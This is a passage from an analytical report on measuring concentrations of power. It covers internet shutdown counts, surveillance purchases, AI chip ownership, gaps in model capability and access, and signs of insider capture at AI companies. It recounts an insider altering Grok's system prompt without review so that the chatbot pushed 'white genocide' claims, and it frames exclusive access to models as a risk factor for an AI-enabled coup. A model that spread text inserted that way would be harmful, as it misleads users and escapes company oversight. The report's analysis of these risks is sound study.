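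Because devices inside a total internet blackout cannot report it, projects such as Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA) and Cloudflare Radar look from outside for sudden drops in a country's or region's signals or traffic. They can detect a blackout within hours, far faster than an annual survey. But the Internet Society warns that they have trouble detecting shutdowns in a single neighbourhood, in thinly populated regions with few probes, and on mobile networks, whose traffic is harder to locate. Throttling, the deliberate slowing of a service, is also harder to detect than a complete cut.

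### Counting shutdowns

Incident counts combine these measurements with news reports and personal accounts. The digital rights organisation Access Now and the #KeepItOn coalition maintain a widely used count of internet shutdowns. The coalition defines a shutdown as an intentional disruption that makes the internet or electronic communications inaccessible or effectively unusable for a particular population or place. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023.

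Access Now's count of internet shutdowns rose by 9 from 2024 to 2025, only slightly more than the 8 that later additions contributed to the 2024 total. That total was first put at 296, the figure that appears in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia breaks world record for imposed online blackouts in July* (2025). The 2025 total may also grow, so comparing it with the revised 2024 total probably understates the trend.

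The definition also covers very different events. Myanmar has the most shutdowns, 95, many of them in villages and townships under attack. Shutdowns are counted under the country where people were affected, regardless of who was responsible, so Myanmar's total includes 76 by the military government and 19 by eight other perpetrators. The United States appears for the first time because TikTok went offline for 14 hours in January 2025, under a law that the Supreme Court had upheld. Lithuania appears because it blocked two Russian social networks in line with European Union sanctions. Anyone using the data to look for power concentration would first have to sort the incidents by perpetrator and motive. The Internet Society's own dataset, Pulse, recorded 59 exam-related shutdowns in 2025, which governments justify as a way to stop cheating.

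People often dispute whether an internet outage was deliberate. On 23 October 2025, during vote counting and protests, Cameroon lost much of its internet access for most of a day. The Internet Society notes that the state operator and private providers blamed a cable landing station, while activists suspected the government. Rosson and Anthonio count the outage as a shutdown because they think the quick recovery points to tampering with the cable. This is weak evidence, since some technical faults can also be fixed quickly.

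The Internet Society also tested whether a shutdown in one country is an early warning of a first shutdown in a bordering country. Among countries with no recorded shutdown, the probability of a first one was 9.5 per cent in a year after a bordering country had a shutdown, and about 1 per cent otherwise. About 90 per cent of warnings based on this signal would therefore be false alarms. The Internet Society does not claim that governments copy one another, and the pattern may arise because bordering countries share a war or an economic crisis.

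### Two counts of Russia's shutdowns

Rosson and Anthonio record 19 shutdowns in Russia in 2025. Na Svyazi, a Russian project that collects users' complaints and verifies them with technical tools, recorded 2,099 in July alone, according to Meduza's *Russia saw record 2,099 mobile Internet shutdowns in July, researchers say* (2025). Kohanets reports in *Russia Recorded Nearly 12,000 Internet Shutdowns Since May 2025, Report Says* that the project recorded 11,903 from May to 29 December.

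The two projects' figures probably differ because they count different units. Na Svyazi's July figure averages 68 a day in a country with more than 80 regions, which is roughly what counting each affected region once a day would give. Access Now probably groups repeated cuts into longer incidents. The Internet Society goes further, treating Russia's blocking of social media since February 2022 as one incident that had lasted 1,404 days by the end of 2025.

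Russia's ranking depends on the unit counted. By Access Now's count, it comes well behind Myanmar and India, which had 65 shutdowns. But The Moscow Times' *In Moscow, a Week of Mobile Internet Shutdowns* (2026) reports that the research group Top10VPN ranked Russia first for disruptions in 2025. As with the democracy indices, changes within one count are more informative. Na Svyazi recorded 69 shutdowns in May, 662 in June and 2,099 in July. Some of that growth may come from more people sending in complaints, but a thirtyfold rise in two months is hard to explain that way alone.

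Neither count shows why the shutdowns happened. Regional authorities said the shutdowns were meant to stop Ukrainian drones, which reportedly navigate by mobile networks. *State control over the internet and digital platforms*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites an investigation by Na Svyazi and the news outlet The Insider, which found that only about 40 per cent of 200 shutdowns between 1 May and 18 June 2025 coincided with drone attacks. Some of the others may have been precautions against attacks that never came.

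A change in the law is clearer evidence of concentration than either total. In February 2026 Russia authorised its Federal Security Service to carry out shutdowns when ordered by presidential decree, which in Vesteinsson's view effectively lets Vladimir Putin shut down the internet for any reason. Shutdown counts would not reflect this law until someone used it.

### Records of what governments buy

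People are less likely to notice a camera recognising them than a website that will not load, so researchers who study surveillance look for purchases and contracts. Steven Feldstein compiled the AI Global Surveillance Index for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The index lists governments that use AI for surveillance, including facial recognition, predictive policing and "smart city" camera platforms, and the companies that supply them. He found such systems in at least 75 of 176 countries in 2019 and in 97 of 179 in the 2022 edition.

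Feldstein relied on public sources such as news reports, so some of the increase may come from better reporting. The headline figure also counts all user countries equally, whether they have cameras at one airport or on every street. The index is not designed to separate lawful uses from abusive ones.

Carnegie's inventory of commercial spyware and digital forensics lists 74 governments that obtained tools for breaking into phones from private companies between 2011 and 2023. Much of what the public knows about this trade comes from leaks and from traces that investigators find on victims' phones. The count is therefore a minimum, and a purchase may appear in the inventory years after the hacking began.

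Purchase records become more useful when researchers can match them to events. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched almost three million Chinese government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with over 9,000 incidents of unrest from a database that extracts events from news reports. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI, along with high-resolution cameras, after unrest in their area.

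They then tested whether the purchases reduced later unrest. Because places that bought more already had more unrest, the researchers used changes in the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest and which governments can't control. Weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest in places that had invested more in facial recognition than it did elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more software for both commercial customers and the state.

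This is some of the best available evidence that AI surveillance has an effect, but governments that buy facial recognition may tighten control in other ways at the same time, and the weather comparison cannot fully separate the effects. The measure of unrest depends on news coverage, so it would also fall if censors or frightened witnesses kept protests out of the news. The contract data end in 2019, before today's language models, which can read messages as well as match faces.

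### Ownership, reach and manpower

The table sets out what each dataset covers and whether it records capacity, use or effect.

| Dataset | Coverage | Period | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Society Project, by Mechkova and colleagues | 179 countries | 2000–2025 | Capacity and use, as experts judge them |
| Freedom on the Net, by Vesteinsson | 38 countries | June 2025–May 2026 | Mostly use, plus new laws |
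| OONI | Wherever volunteers run tests | Continuous | Use |
| Access Now's shutdown record, by Rosson and Anthonio | 52 countries in 2025 | Since 2016 | Use |
| Pulse, by the Internet Society | 61 countries | 2019–2025 | Use |
| Carnegie's AI surveillance index | 179 countries | 2022 edition | Mostly capacity |
| Carnegie's spyware inventory | 74 governments | 2011–2023 | Capacity |
| Beraja and colleagues | Localities in China | 2013–2020 | Capacity and effect |

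These sources record the ownership of surveillance systems far better than their use. A contract may list the supplier, the price and the number of cameras, but it seldom shows how many people the system covers, how many matches it sends to the police or what the police do with them. Suppose two cities buy the same facial-recognition system. In one, forty officers check each match against a court order. In the other, the system sends every match straight to patrol cars and three people maintain it. Both cities would look the same in Carnegie's index, although only the second has reduced the number of officials who could refuse an order.

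Measuring that difference would take figures that police forces hold but rarely publish, such as searches per month, the share of matches that an officer rejects, and the number of staff who handle them. Police staffing figures could help show whether AI lets fewer officials do the work, which nobody can tell from these datasets alone.

Selective control can also make shutdown figures look better, because a government that can identify and punish individuals has less reason to cut everybody off. India's 65 shutdowns in 2025 were its fewest since 2017. In December, however, officials in Jammu and Kashmir imposed a two-month ban on unauthorised virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around blocks. Rosson and Anthonio report that police then penalised about 800 users, in some cases after searching their phones.

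After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the government cut most of the population off from the internet for about 88 days. By May, Vesteinsson writes, providers were selling "Internet Pro" packages that reached the global internet, at five times the usual price, to customers who consented to surveillance. A count of shutdowns would show an improvement when ordinary service resumed, even if the authorities could still decide who may connect.

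### Lost funding and lost data

Several of these datasets have become weaker since 2025. Freedom House reported in *As Authoritarians Invest in Online Censorship, Democracies Must Meet the Challenge* (2025) that the American freeze on foreign aid had removed funding for Freedom on the Net. The next edition left out 34 countries. For early warning, a missing country is worse than one with a bad score, because the scores cannot show a decline there.

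The damage extends beyond Freedom House. The Guardian's *US funding for global internet freedom effectively gutted* (2026) cites a former American official who said the US government's Internet Freedom programme had issued no grants that year. A European expert said much of the field depended on the programme. Rosson and Anthonio call the cuts to civil society groups catastrophic, though Access Now still published its full count for 2025.

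Older evidence is also disappearing. The Internet Society could no longer consult Oracle Internet Intelligence, a useful tool for studying outages, or IODA's data from before 2022. This is one reason the older shutdowns it records are more often unconfirmed than the recent ones. It recommends that projects publish backed-up data and static images of their graphs, and archive official shutdown orders before governments take them offline.

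## Who owns AI chips and who can build the strongest models

Training or running the strongest AI models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and a few companies design, make and own most of them. If one company came to control the chip supply, or only one developer could still build the strongest models, everyone else would have to depend on that company. Researchers track both possibilities, but the percentages they publish are less precise than they look.

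### How researchers estimate who owns the chips

No public register lists the owners of AI chips. The most detailed public estimates are in *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset that Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, compiles from company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. It covers 2022 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each designer sold and then divides them among the buyers.

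Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, the largest designer, has sold by dividing revenue by price. Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter and reported $81.6 billion for the three months to 26 April 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). Epoch AI takes the part that comes from AI processors, splits it between chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and divides each amount by an average price pieced together from press and analyst reports. The assumed price makes a large difference to the result. For example, Epoch AI estimates revenue from Nvidia's Hopper chips at about $126 billion, which implies 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each but 5 million at $25,000.

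Epoch AI's estimates can be checked against totals from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model produced 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8 per cent too many, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15 per cent too few. Other designers disclose less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of its 90 per cent intervals span a factor of about two and that its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain. It adds different chips together by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on their peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100.

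The second step requires more judgement. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among buyers using analysts' figures, such as Bloomberg's estimate that Microsoft accounts for 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue, and compares the result with each buyer's reported capital spending. Meta's spending grew so fast in 2025 that Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales from about 11 to about 13 per cent.

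Analysts can also estimate chip ownership from data centres. Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment going up, and permits for generators and grid connections indicate how much power a site will use. Dividing that power by what each chip needs gives an approximate number of chips. Epoch AI used its data-centre estimates to calculate that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It also checked its figure for CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips. At the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI had estimated for a large site in Abilene, Texas, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would hold 734,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 781,000 from the main method. This is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would give, because both calculations rely on Epoch AI's assumptions about how much power a chip uses.

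Epoch AI's count leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are few compared with Google's and Amazon's. It also excludes Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Chips count as owned once Nvidia or another vendor books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

### Shares of design, manufacture and ownership

According to figures quoted by Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI compute.

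The last figure appears to be a mistake. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the world's compute to five companies, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. *Who owns the world's compute?*, by Epoch AI, puts Google's share highest, at around 25 per cent. Microsoft has just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. On these numbers, Google, Microsoft and Amazon together hold a little over half of the world's compute.

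Epoch AI's figure for the five companies' share depends on the edition. One edition shows a rise from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, while the post that gives two-thirds starts from about 60 per cent. Each shows a rise of 7 or 8 points, but combining the start of one with the end of the other could give a rise of 4 or 11 points.

Nvidia's 83 per cent is its share of one quarter's sales by value, not of computing capacity. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, which provide about three quarters of its compute, or nearly a fifth of the world's. Nvidia's share of existing capacity therefore can't be much above 80 per cent, and chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei reduce it further. TSMC's 90 per cent understates its position, because Nvidia's competitors also depend on it. Google's partner Broadcom orders the TPUs from TSMC, so a stoppage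 there would also halt production of the main alternative to Nvidia's chips. AI chips also depend on memory, which Epoch AI estimates rose from 52 to 63 per cent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025.

A company with 83 per cent of a market contributes 83² = 6,889 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The remaining 17 per cent adds almost nothing if many small firms share it and 289 points if one firm has it all. The table shows the same calculation for the other shares.

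| What is shared out | Period | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip sales, by value | Q1 2026 | Nvidia 83% | 6,890–7,180 |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Latest figure in Stead and Hobbs | TSMC about 90% | 8,100–8,200 |
| Ownership of AI compute | Q4 2025 | Google 25%, Microsoft 17%, Amazon 12%, Meta 11%, Oracle 5% | 1,230–1,350 |
| AI infrastructure spending, by country | Q1 2026 | United States 75.7%, China 8.7% | 5,810–5,890 |

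Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. Chip design and manufacture are far above that threshold, while chip ownership is only moderately concentrated. However, the HHI for one stage doesn't reflect concentration at earlier stages. The five largest owners are separate companies, but all of them rely on TSMC, and all except Google rely mainly on Nvidia.

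IDC (2026), a market research firm, puts American spending at $67.9 billion for the quarter and Chinese spending at $7.8 billion. Spending in the Middle East and Africa more than tripled in a year, but only to $1.1 billion. These figures do not measure ownership, because a data centre in the Gulf may belong to an American company. Epoch AI notes that the large American cloud companies often build abroad.

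Ownership also differs from use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 8 per cent of the world total implied by the figures above. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably goes to things other than frontier AI. Google and Meta, for example, need a lot of it to choose advertisements and recommend posts. An owner could shift those chips to a frontier model without changing the ownership figures. Epoch AI now has a separate series estimating how much compute five frontier developers use, which would be the better place to look for such a shift.

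### Counting business ties instead of market shares

Calculating market shares requires defining the market. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Sarah Cen and colleagues avoided this by recording which organisations supply, fund, own or work with one another. They started with 36 model developers, searched Google month by month from November 2022 for news of their deals, and used a language model to extract relationships from over 13,000 documents. Their map covers about 9,700 organisations. They checked 50 relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full. Of the other five, four had sources they could no longer check and one had the wrong status.

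For the 3,677 companies with established ties, they calculated an HHI of 0.020, or 200 points on the usual scale, and a Gini coefficient of 0.835. The Gini coefficient ranges from 0, when all companies have the same number of ties, to 1, when one company has them all. For compute and hardware alone, the Gini was 0.881, but the HHI was only 540 points. Concentration therefore seems extreme by the Gini but minimal by the HHI.

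The Gini and the HHI can diverge when there are many companies. If 50 of 1,000 companies share all the ties equally and the other 950 have none, the Gini is 0.95, but the HHI is 200 because each of the 50 has only 2 per cent. A market with four equal firms has a Gini of 0, even though its buyers have far less choice, and an HHI of 2,500. The HHI is the better guide to whether a customer could go elsewhere, provided that the shares measure the right thing.

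An HHI based on ties understates a monopolist's dominance, because each tie counts towards both companies. If a monopolist sells to 100 customers who have no other ties, it has 100 per cent of the market and the HHI based on sales is 10,000. But it has only 100 of the 200 ends of those ties, so the HHI based on ties is about 2,525. TSMC is hard to replace, yet it is not among the fifteen companies with the most ties. It does rank first on SpringRank, a score of how far upstream a company sits in the supply network. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that shares based on revenue would probably show higher concentration.

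Their measures only partly support their conclusion that concentration is rising. The Gini and the top tenth's share of ties fell during 2023 and have risen since. But the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI rose between late 2022 and mid-2026, which means the HHI fell. The Gini and the top tenth's share could rise while the HHI fell if more companies became hubs and an even larger number joined with one or two ties each.

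The map cannot include private deals, and it misses many that only paywalled or non-English sources report. About 80 per cent of its monthly ties appear in only one document each. A tie's weight does not depend on the money involved. In February 2026, reports of Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI ranged from roughly $20 billion to a possible $100 billion, which Huang said was never a commitment. The map is most useful for tracing who depends on whom. For example, it shows an investment relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI in all 48 months.

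### How far behind the other developers are

A large stock of chips does not guarantee the best model, so analysts need to track capability separately. One indicator is how often the record score on a benchmark, or on an index that combines several, passes to a different developer. Frequent changes suggest that no developer can count on staying ahead. But two developers that are nearly level may swap places with every release while everyone else falls years behind, so analysts also need to measure how far the third and fourth developers are behind the leader.

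Analysts can state that gap in points or in months, and the difference in what the models can do can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. If scores at the frontier rise by 12 points a year, a developer six months behind trails by 6 points. If progress doubles to 24 points a year, a developer still six months behind trails by 12.

The lag of open-weight models behind proprietary ones matters most for power concentration. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, and its developer cannot take them back. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that cheaper open-weight models match expensive proprietary ones after a short delay, often less than a year. The true lag is longer if developers are withholding stronger models from the public. Running a model also takes chips, so someone who can download one may be unable to run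 a million copies of it.

A short lag today does not settle whether the gap will close. Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier developer, which spends exponentially more on compute, with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms, so even the second one's effective compute grows, though more slowly. A measure of performance P is "meek" if the difference between them eventually disappears:

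P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞, for all b > a > 1

Here C₀ is the compute both developers start with, t is time, b is the frontier developer's growth factor, and a is the other developer's. A measure that doesn't meet this condition is "mighty". Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same ceiling. Under mild conditions, a measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and very few useful measures do.

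A benchmark scored from 0 to 100 is therefore meek, while the length of the tasks a model can complete is usually mighty, although both may describe the same skill. Suppose a cheaper model and a frontier model both start with an error rate of 40 per cent per step, and in each period the cheaper model halves its rate while the frontier model divides its rate by four.

| Period | Error rates, cheaper and frontier | Gap in accuracy | Steps each can complete half the time |
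|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% and 10% | 10 points | 3 and 7 |
| 3 | 5% and 0.6% | 4.4 points | 14 and 111 |
| 5 | 1.25% and 0.04% | 1.2 points | 55 and 1,774 |
| 7 | 0.31% and 0.002% | 0.3 points | 221 and about 28,400 |

A programmer who checks every step would soon stop caring which model she uses, but for someone who wants to hand over a whole project, the frontier model's lead would grow in every period. These periods may be long, because Fogelson and colleagues calculate, using a standard estimate of how training compute reduces errors, that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute.

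Gaps between models close with time on some measures but not on others, so the choice of measure should depend on what somebody could do with the lead. A model that is nearly always right is good enough for looking up the law or translating a document, and that capability will spread. Running a long hacking campaign or replacing a ministry's staff takes thousands of steps in a row, so a small difference in error rates can decide the outcome.

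The theorems also describe the very long run. A gap that closes in fifteen years can still be dangerous if its holder can use it in the second year. And the theorems assume that everyone gets the same improvements in algorithms, which would be false if the leading developers kept their methods secret.

### When control of supply becomes political power

A supplier gains power over a customer when it can refuse to serve that customer, the customer can't replace it in time, and no rival steps in. American export controls on AI chips are the clearest test so far. Because Nvidia designed so much of the world's supply, the US government could restrict China's access largely by regulating that one company. The government banned sales of Nvidia's H800 chip to China in October 2023 and of the weaker H20 in April 2025.

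Chinese buyers found ways around the export restrictions. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate for legal purchases since 2022 is 400,000, so Chinese buyers may have obtained more compute illegally than legally. As of early 2026, they could also legally rent American chips in other countries. Nvidia's market share was a good indicator that the US government could restrict China's access to chips, but it did not reliably indicate how well the restrictions would work.

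Competition among suppliers protects customers who can split their business, as OpenAI does between Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. It protects them less when a supplier is also an investor in the customer or a competitor. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic, invest in it and build models that compete with its own. Either would lose money by cutting Anthropic off, but each also has a reason to want it to stay dependent.

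Competition also restrains companies better than it restrains governments. If Microsoft tried to dictate terms to a parliament, Amazon and Google would have a commercial reason to offer better ones. But the five largest owners of compute are all American, and a president able to direct all five would in effect control 71 per cent of it. Counting the five as one owner would raise the HHI for ownership from around 1,250 to over 5,000. The higher figure is a worst case, since companies can refuse and courts can intervene, but ordinary market statistics include only the lower one.

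Other governments may want to know how exposed they are. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes dividing the computing power a country controls itself by the total available to it, and doing the same for frontier models. Clancy and Naugle have not yet calculated either ratio from data. The first would need careful interpretation, because it would fall if a country kept its own data centres and rented additional capacity abroad, even though the country could still do everything it could before.

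How quickly a refusal to supply takes effect also depends on the stage of supply. If a chip designer or manufacturer stops selling, its customers could keep using the AI chips they have, which typically last three to six years, while they look for another source. A cloud company can cut off a customer the same day. So OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed to sudden pressure from the companies that rent them compute than from Nvidia, even though the HHI for chip sales is more than five times as high as the HHI for chip ownership.

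## Access to unreleased models and signs of capture inside AI companies

An AI developer can keep its best model off the market so that only insiders can use it. The access gap is the difference between what insiders and outsiders can use. It is the most direct measure of exclusive access, one of the three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup.

### Measuring the access gap

The gap has a time component and a capability component:

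time gap = date outsiders first reach a given level of capability − date insiders first reach it

capability gap = best score available to insiders − best score available to outsiders, on the same test and date

Analysts can calculate the exact time between a model's internal availability and its release only after the model is released. Until then, they know only the minimum, which is the time elapsed so far. Developers also release models in stages, to selected partners before the public and for some purposes before others, so the gap for a single model can differ by user and purpose.

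Anthropic's Mythos models are the better documented of the two main cases from 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version on 24 February. On 7 April the company announced that it would not release the model to the public because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Instead, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access for cybersecurity work only. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June.

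A week later the public got Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as a newer restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has additional classifiers, programs that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests. On other subjects, Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5. For most work, the public therefore waited 105 days for a model as good as the one staff had in February. The gap remained for advanced hacking, because Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws.

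The internal deployment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a restricted period before wider use by staff but gives no dates. The model was already in safety testing on 10 August, when Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) appeared. Testers therefore had access at least 24 days before the launch and may have had it much earlier.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra first to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, and that paying users and software developers would get it within days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and that members of Daybreak Blue, the programme's lower tier, would follow.

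| Who gets access | Anthropic's Mythos models | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 24 February 2026 | No published date; in testing by 10 August |
| Selected outsiders, with advanced cyber capabilities | About 50 organisations in April, about 150 more from June | A small group of testers from September, then Daybreak Blue |
| The public, with cyber safeguards | 9 June, as Fable 5 | Days after 3 September |
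| The public, without them | No date | No date |

The capability gap between public and restricted access depends heavily on the tier. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* quotes OpenAI's figures for an earlier generation of models on advanced cyber requests, such as chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only the higher Daybreak Red tier could use, completed 95.0 per cent of them. The public model completed 1.5 per cent, or 2.0 per cent with access through the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. These percentages reflect willingness as well as skill, since they count refusals and failed attempts alike as uncompleted.

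The gap can reopen with each new model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that in November OpenAI gave a few Red customers a model that OpenAI says beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that the company did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. If staff still use it, outsiders cannot measure the resulting gap.

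Governments can also create gaps in access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter it received on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The order did not bar Anthropic's American employees, so for a time legal access to the models depended partly on nationality. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that other public models could find the same minor flaws.

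### Restriction for safety and restriction for advantage

A company that withholds a model because it fears misuse may behave the same way as one that wants an advantage. Both keep the model internal, choose who else may use it, and cite a danger, which may be real in either case. Three facts can help distinguish them: whether the company published its criteria for access, whether several independent organisations received the model, and whether the restriction has an end date.

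A rejected applicant can use published criteria to show that the company broke its own rules. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. OpenAI lists identity checks, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity as factors for Daybreak access. Both companies publish their criteria, but neither specifies what would be enough to qualify, and each decides who gets access.

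Independent recipients can check a developer's claims and would notice if it favoured companies it has ties to. The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, but also four of Anthropic's suppliers and backers: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Early access therefore went partly to companies that already dominate AI compute. The June expansion made the group more diverse. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names public bodies among the company's recipients, including NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Such bodies are less likely than a supplier to share a commercial interest in keeping others out.

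Neither company set an end date. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027). If several of them then release such models without restrictions, withholding Mythos will prevent much less misuse, and Anthropic will need another reason to keep the restriction. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers who remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

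For cybersecurity, the evidence fits a safety motive better than a bid for advantage. A company that mainly wanted to exploit Mythos would be unlikely to give it to about 200 organisations, including Google, a direct competitor. But those organisations are allowed to use it only for cybersecurity. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that Anthropic's own staff used it "quite broadly", often with less human interaction than with earlier models. Sharing the model with partners therefore did not narrow the gap between staff and outsiders in research, strategy and most other work.

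The motive for another of Fable 5's restrictions is harder to judge. Its classifiers also block help with building frontier models, such as designing AI chips or systems for large training runs. Anthropic says this help might speed up developers with weaker safeguards. But its terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, and it called an earlier version of this restriction "competitive use safeguards" in a system card heading. Anthropic's treatment of a rival with equally good safeguards would help reveal the motive, because the safety argument gives no reason to refuse that rival but a commercial one does.

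### Signs of insider capture

An access gap becomes more dangerous with insider capture, when a few insiders control the model and escape the company's formal checks. No dataset tracks insider capture, but signs of it appear in companies' share registers, governing documents, software and staff records.

Voting control is easiest to observe in a listed company. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta with a much smaller share of the stock, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him. OpenAI's non-profit foundation held about 26 per cent of the business after a restructuring in October 2025, but it has the right to appoint and remove the business's directors. At Anthropic, a trust whose trustees hold no shares can elect most of the board, although a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

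These formal powers may not work in practice. OpenAI's rules allowed its board to dismiss the chief executive, and the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The episode doesn't prove capture, because the staff may have been right to back him, but it is better evidence of who held power than the rules were.

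Changes to governing documents can provide earlier warning. A change matters most if it moves the power to remove leaders, overrule them or inspect their work. OpenAI's restructuring formally preserved the foundation's right to remove company directors, but nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company board they were supposed to oversee. The number of directors who serve only on the foundation's board is therefore a simple indicator.

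Control over a model's instructions is more specific to AI. Developers give a deployed chatbot a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users normally do not see. In May 2025 somebody at xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process, and then began publishing Grok's prompts. Users noticed this change because it was clumsy. A company could disclose how many people can change a prompt on their own and how many changes skipped review last year. Publishing the prompt helps, but it does not reveal changes made to the model through training.

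Departures from safety, legal and audit roles can reveal problems that documents don't show, so analysts should watch for them. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for controlling future, more powerful AI after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, publicly criticised the company's priorities. But AI researchers change jobs often, so a count of departures is informative only if analysts compare it with turnover in the rest of the company and record the reasons people give.

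The reasons for dismissing staff are often disputed. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which reprints a CNBC report from October 2026, describes OpenAI's dismissal of three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says that all three employees broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but such dismissals can discourage other staff from talking to evaluators, whatever the company intended.

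Secrecy agreements can keep employees' warnings from reaching the public. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and not to reveal that promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company withdrew the threat after journalists published the terms. Because of such clauses, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Whistleblowing policies are easier to check. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only OpenAI had published its full policy. A policy still doesn't show whether staff trust it, so it would be useful to know how many reports staff made, how many reached the board and what happened to the people who made them.

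Compute for undisclosed internal work is the hardest of these signs to observe. Analysts can set an upper limit on it by estimating a developer's total compute and subtracting what the developer needs to serve customers and train the models it has released. The remainder is normally large. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that most of it went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training of released ones. A sudden rise would therefore be a stronger sign than a high level, particularly if the company also released fewer models. The estimate would still not show who inside the company decided how to use the chips.

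### Officials with stakes and staff who change sides

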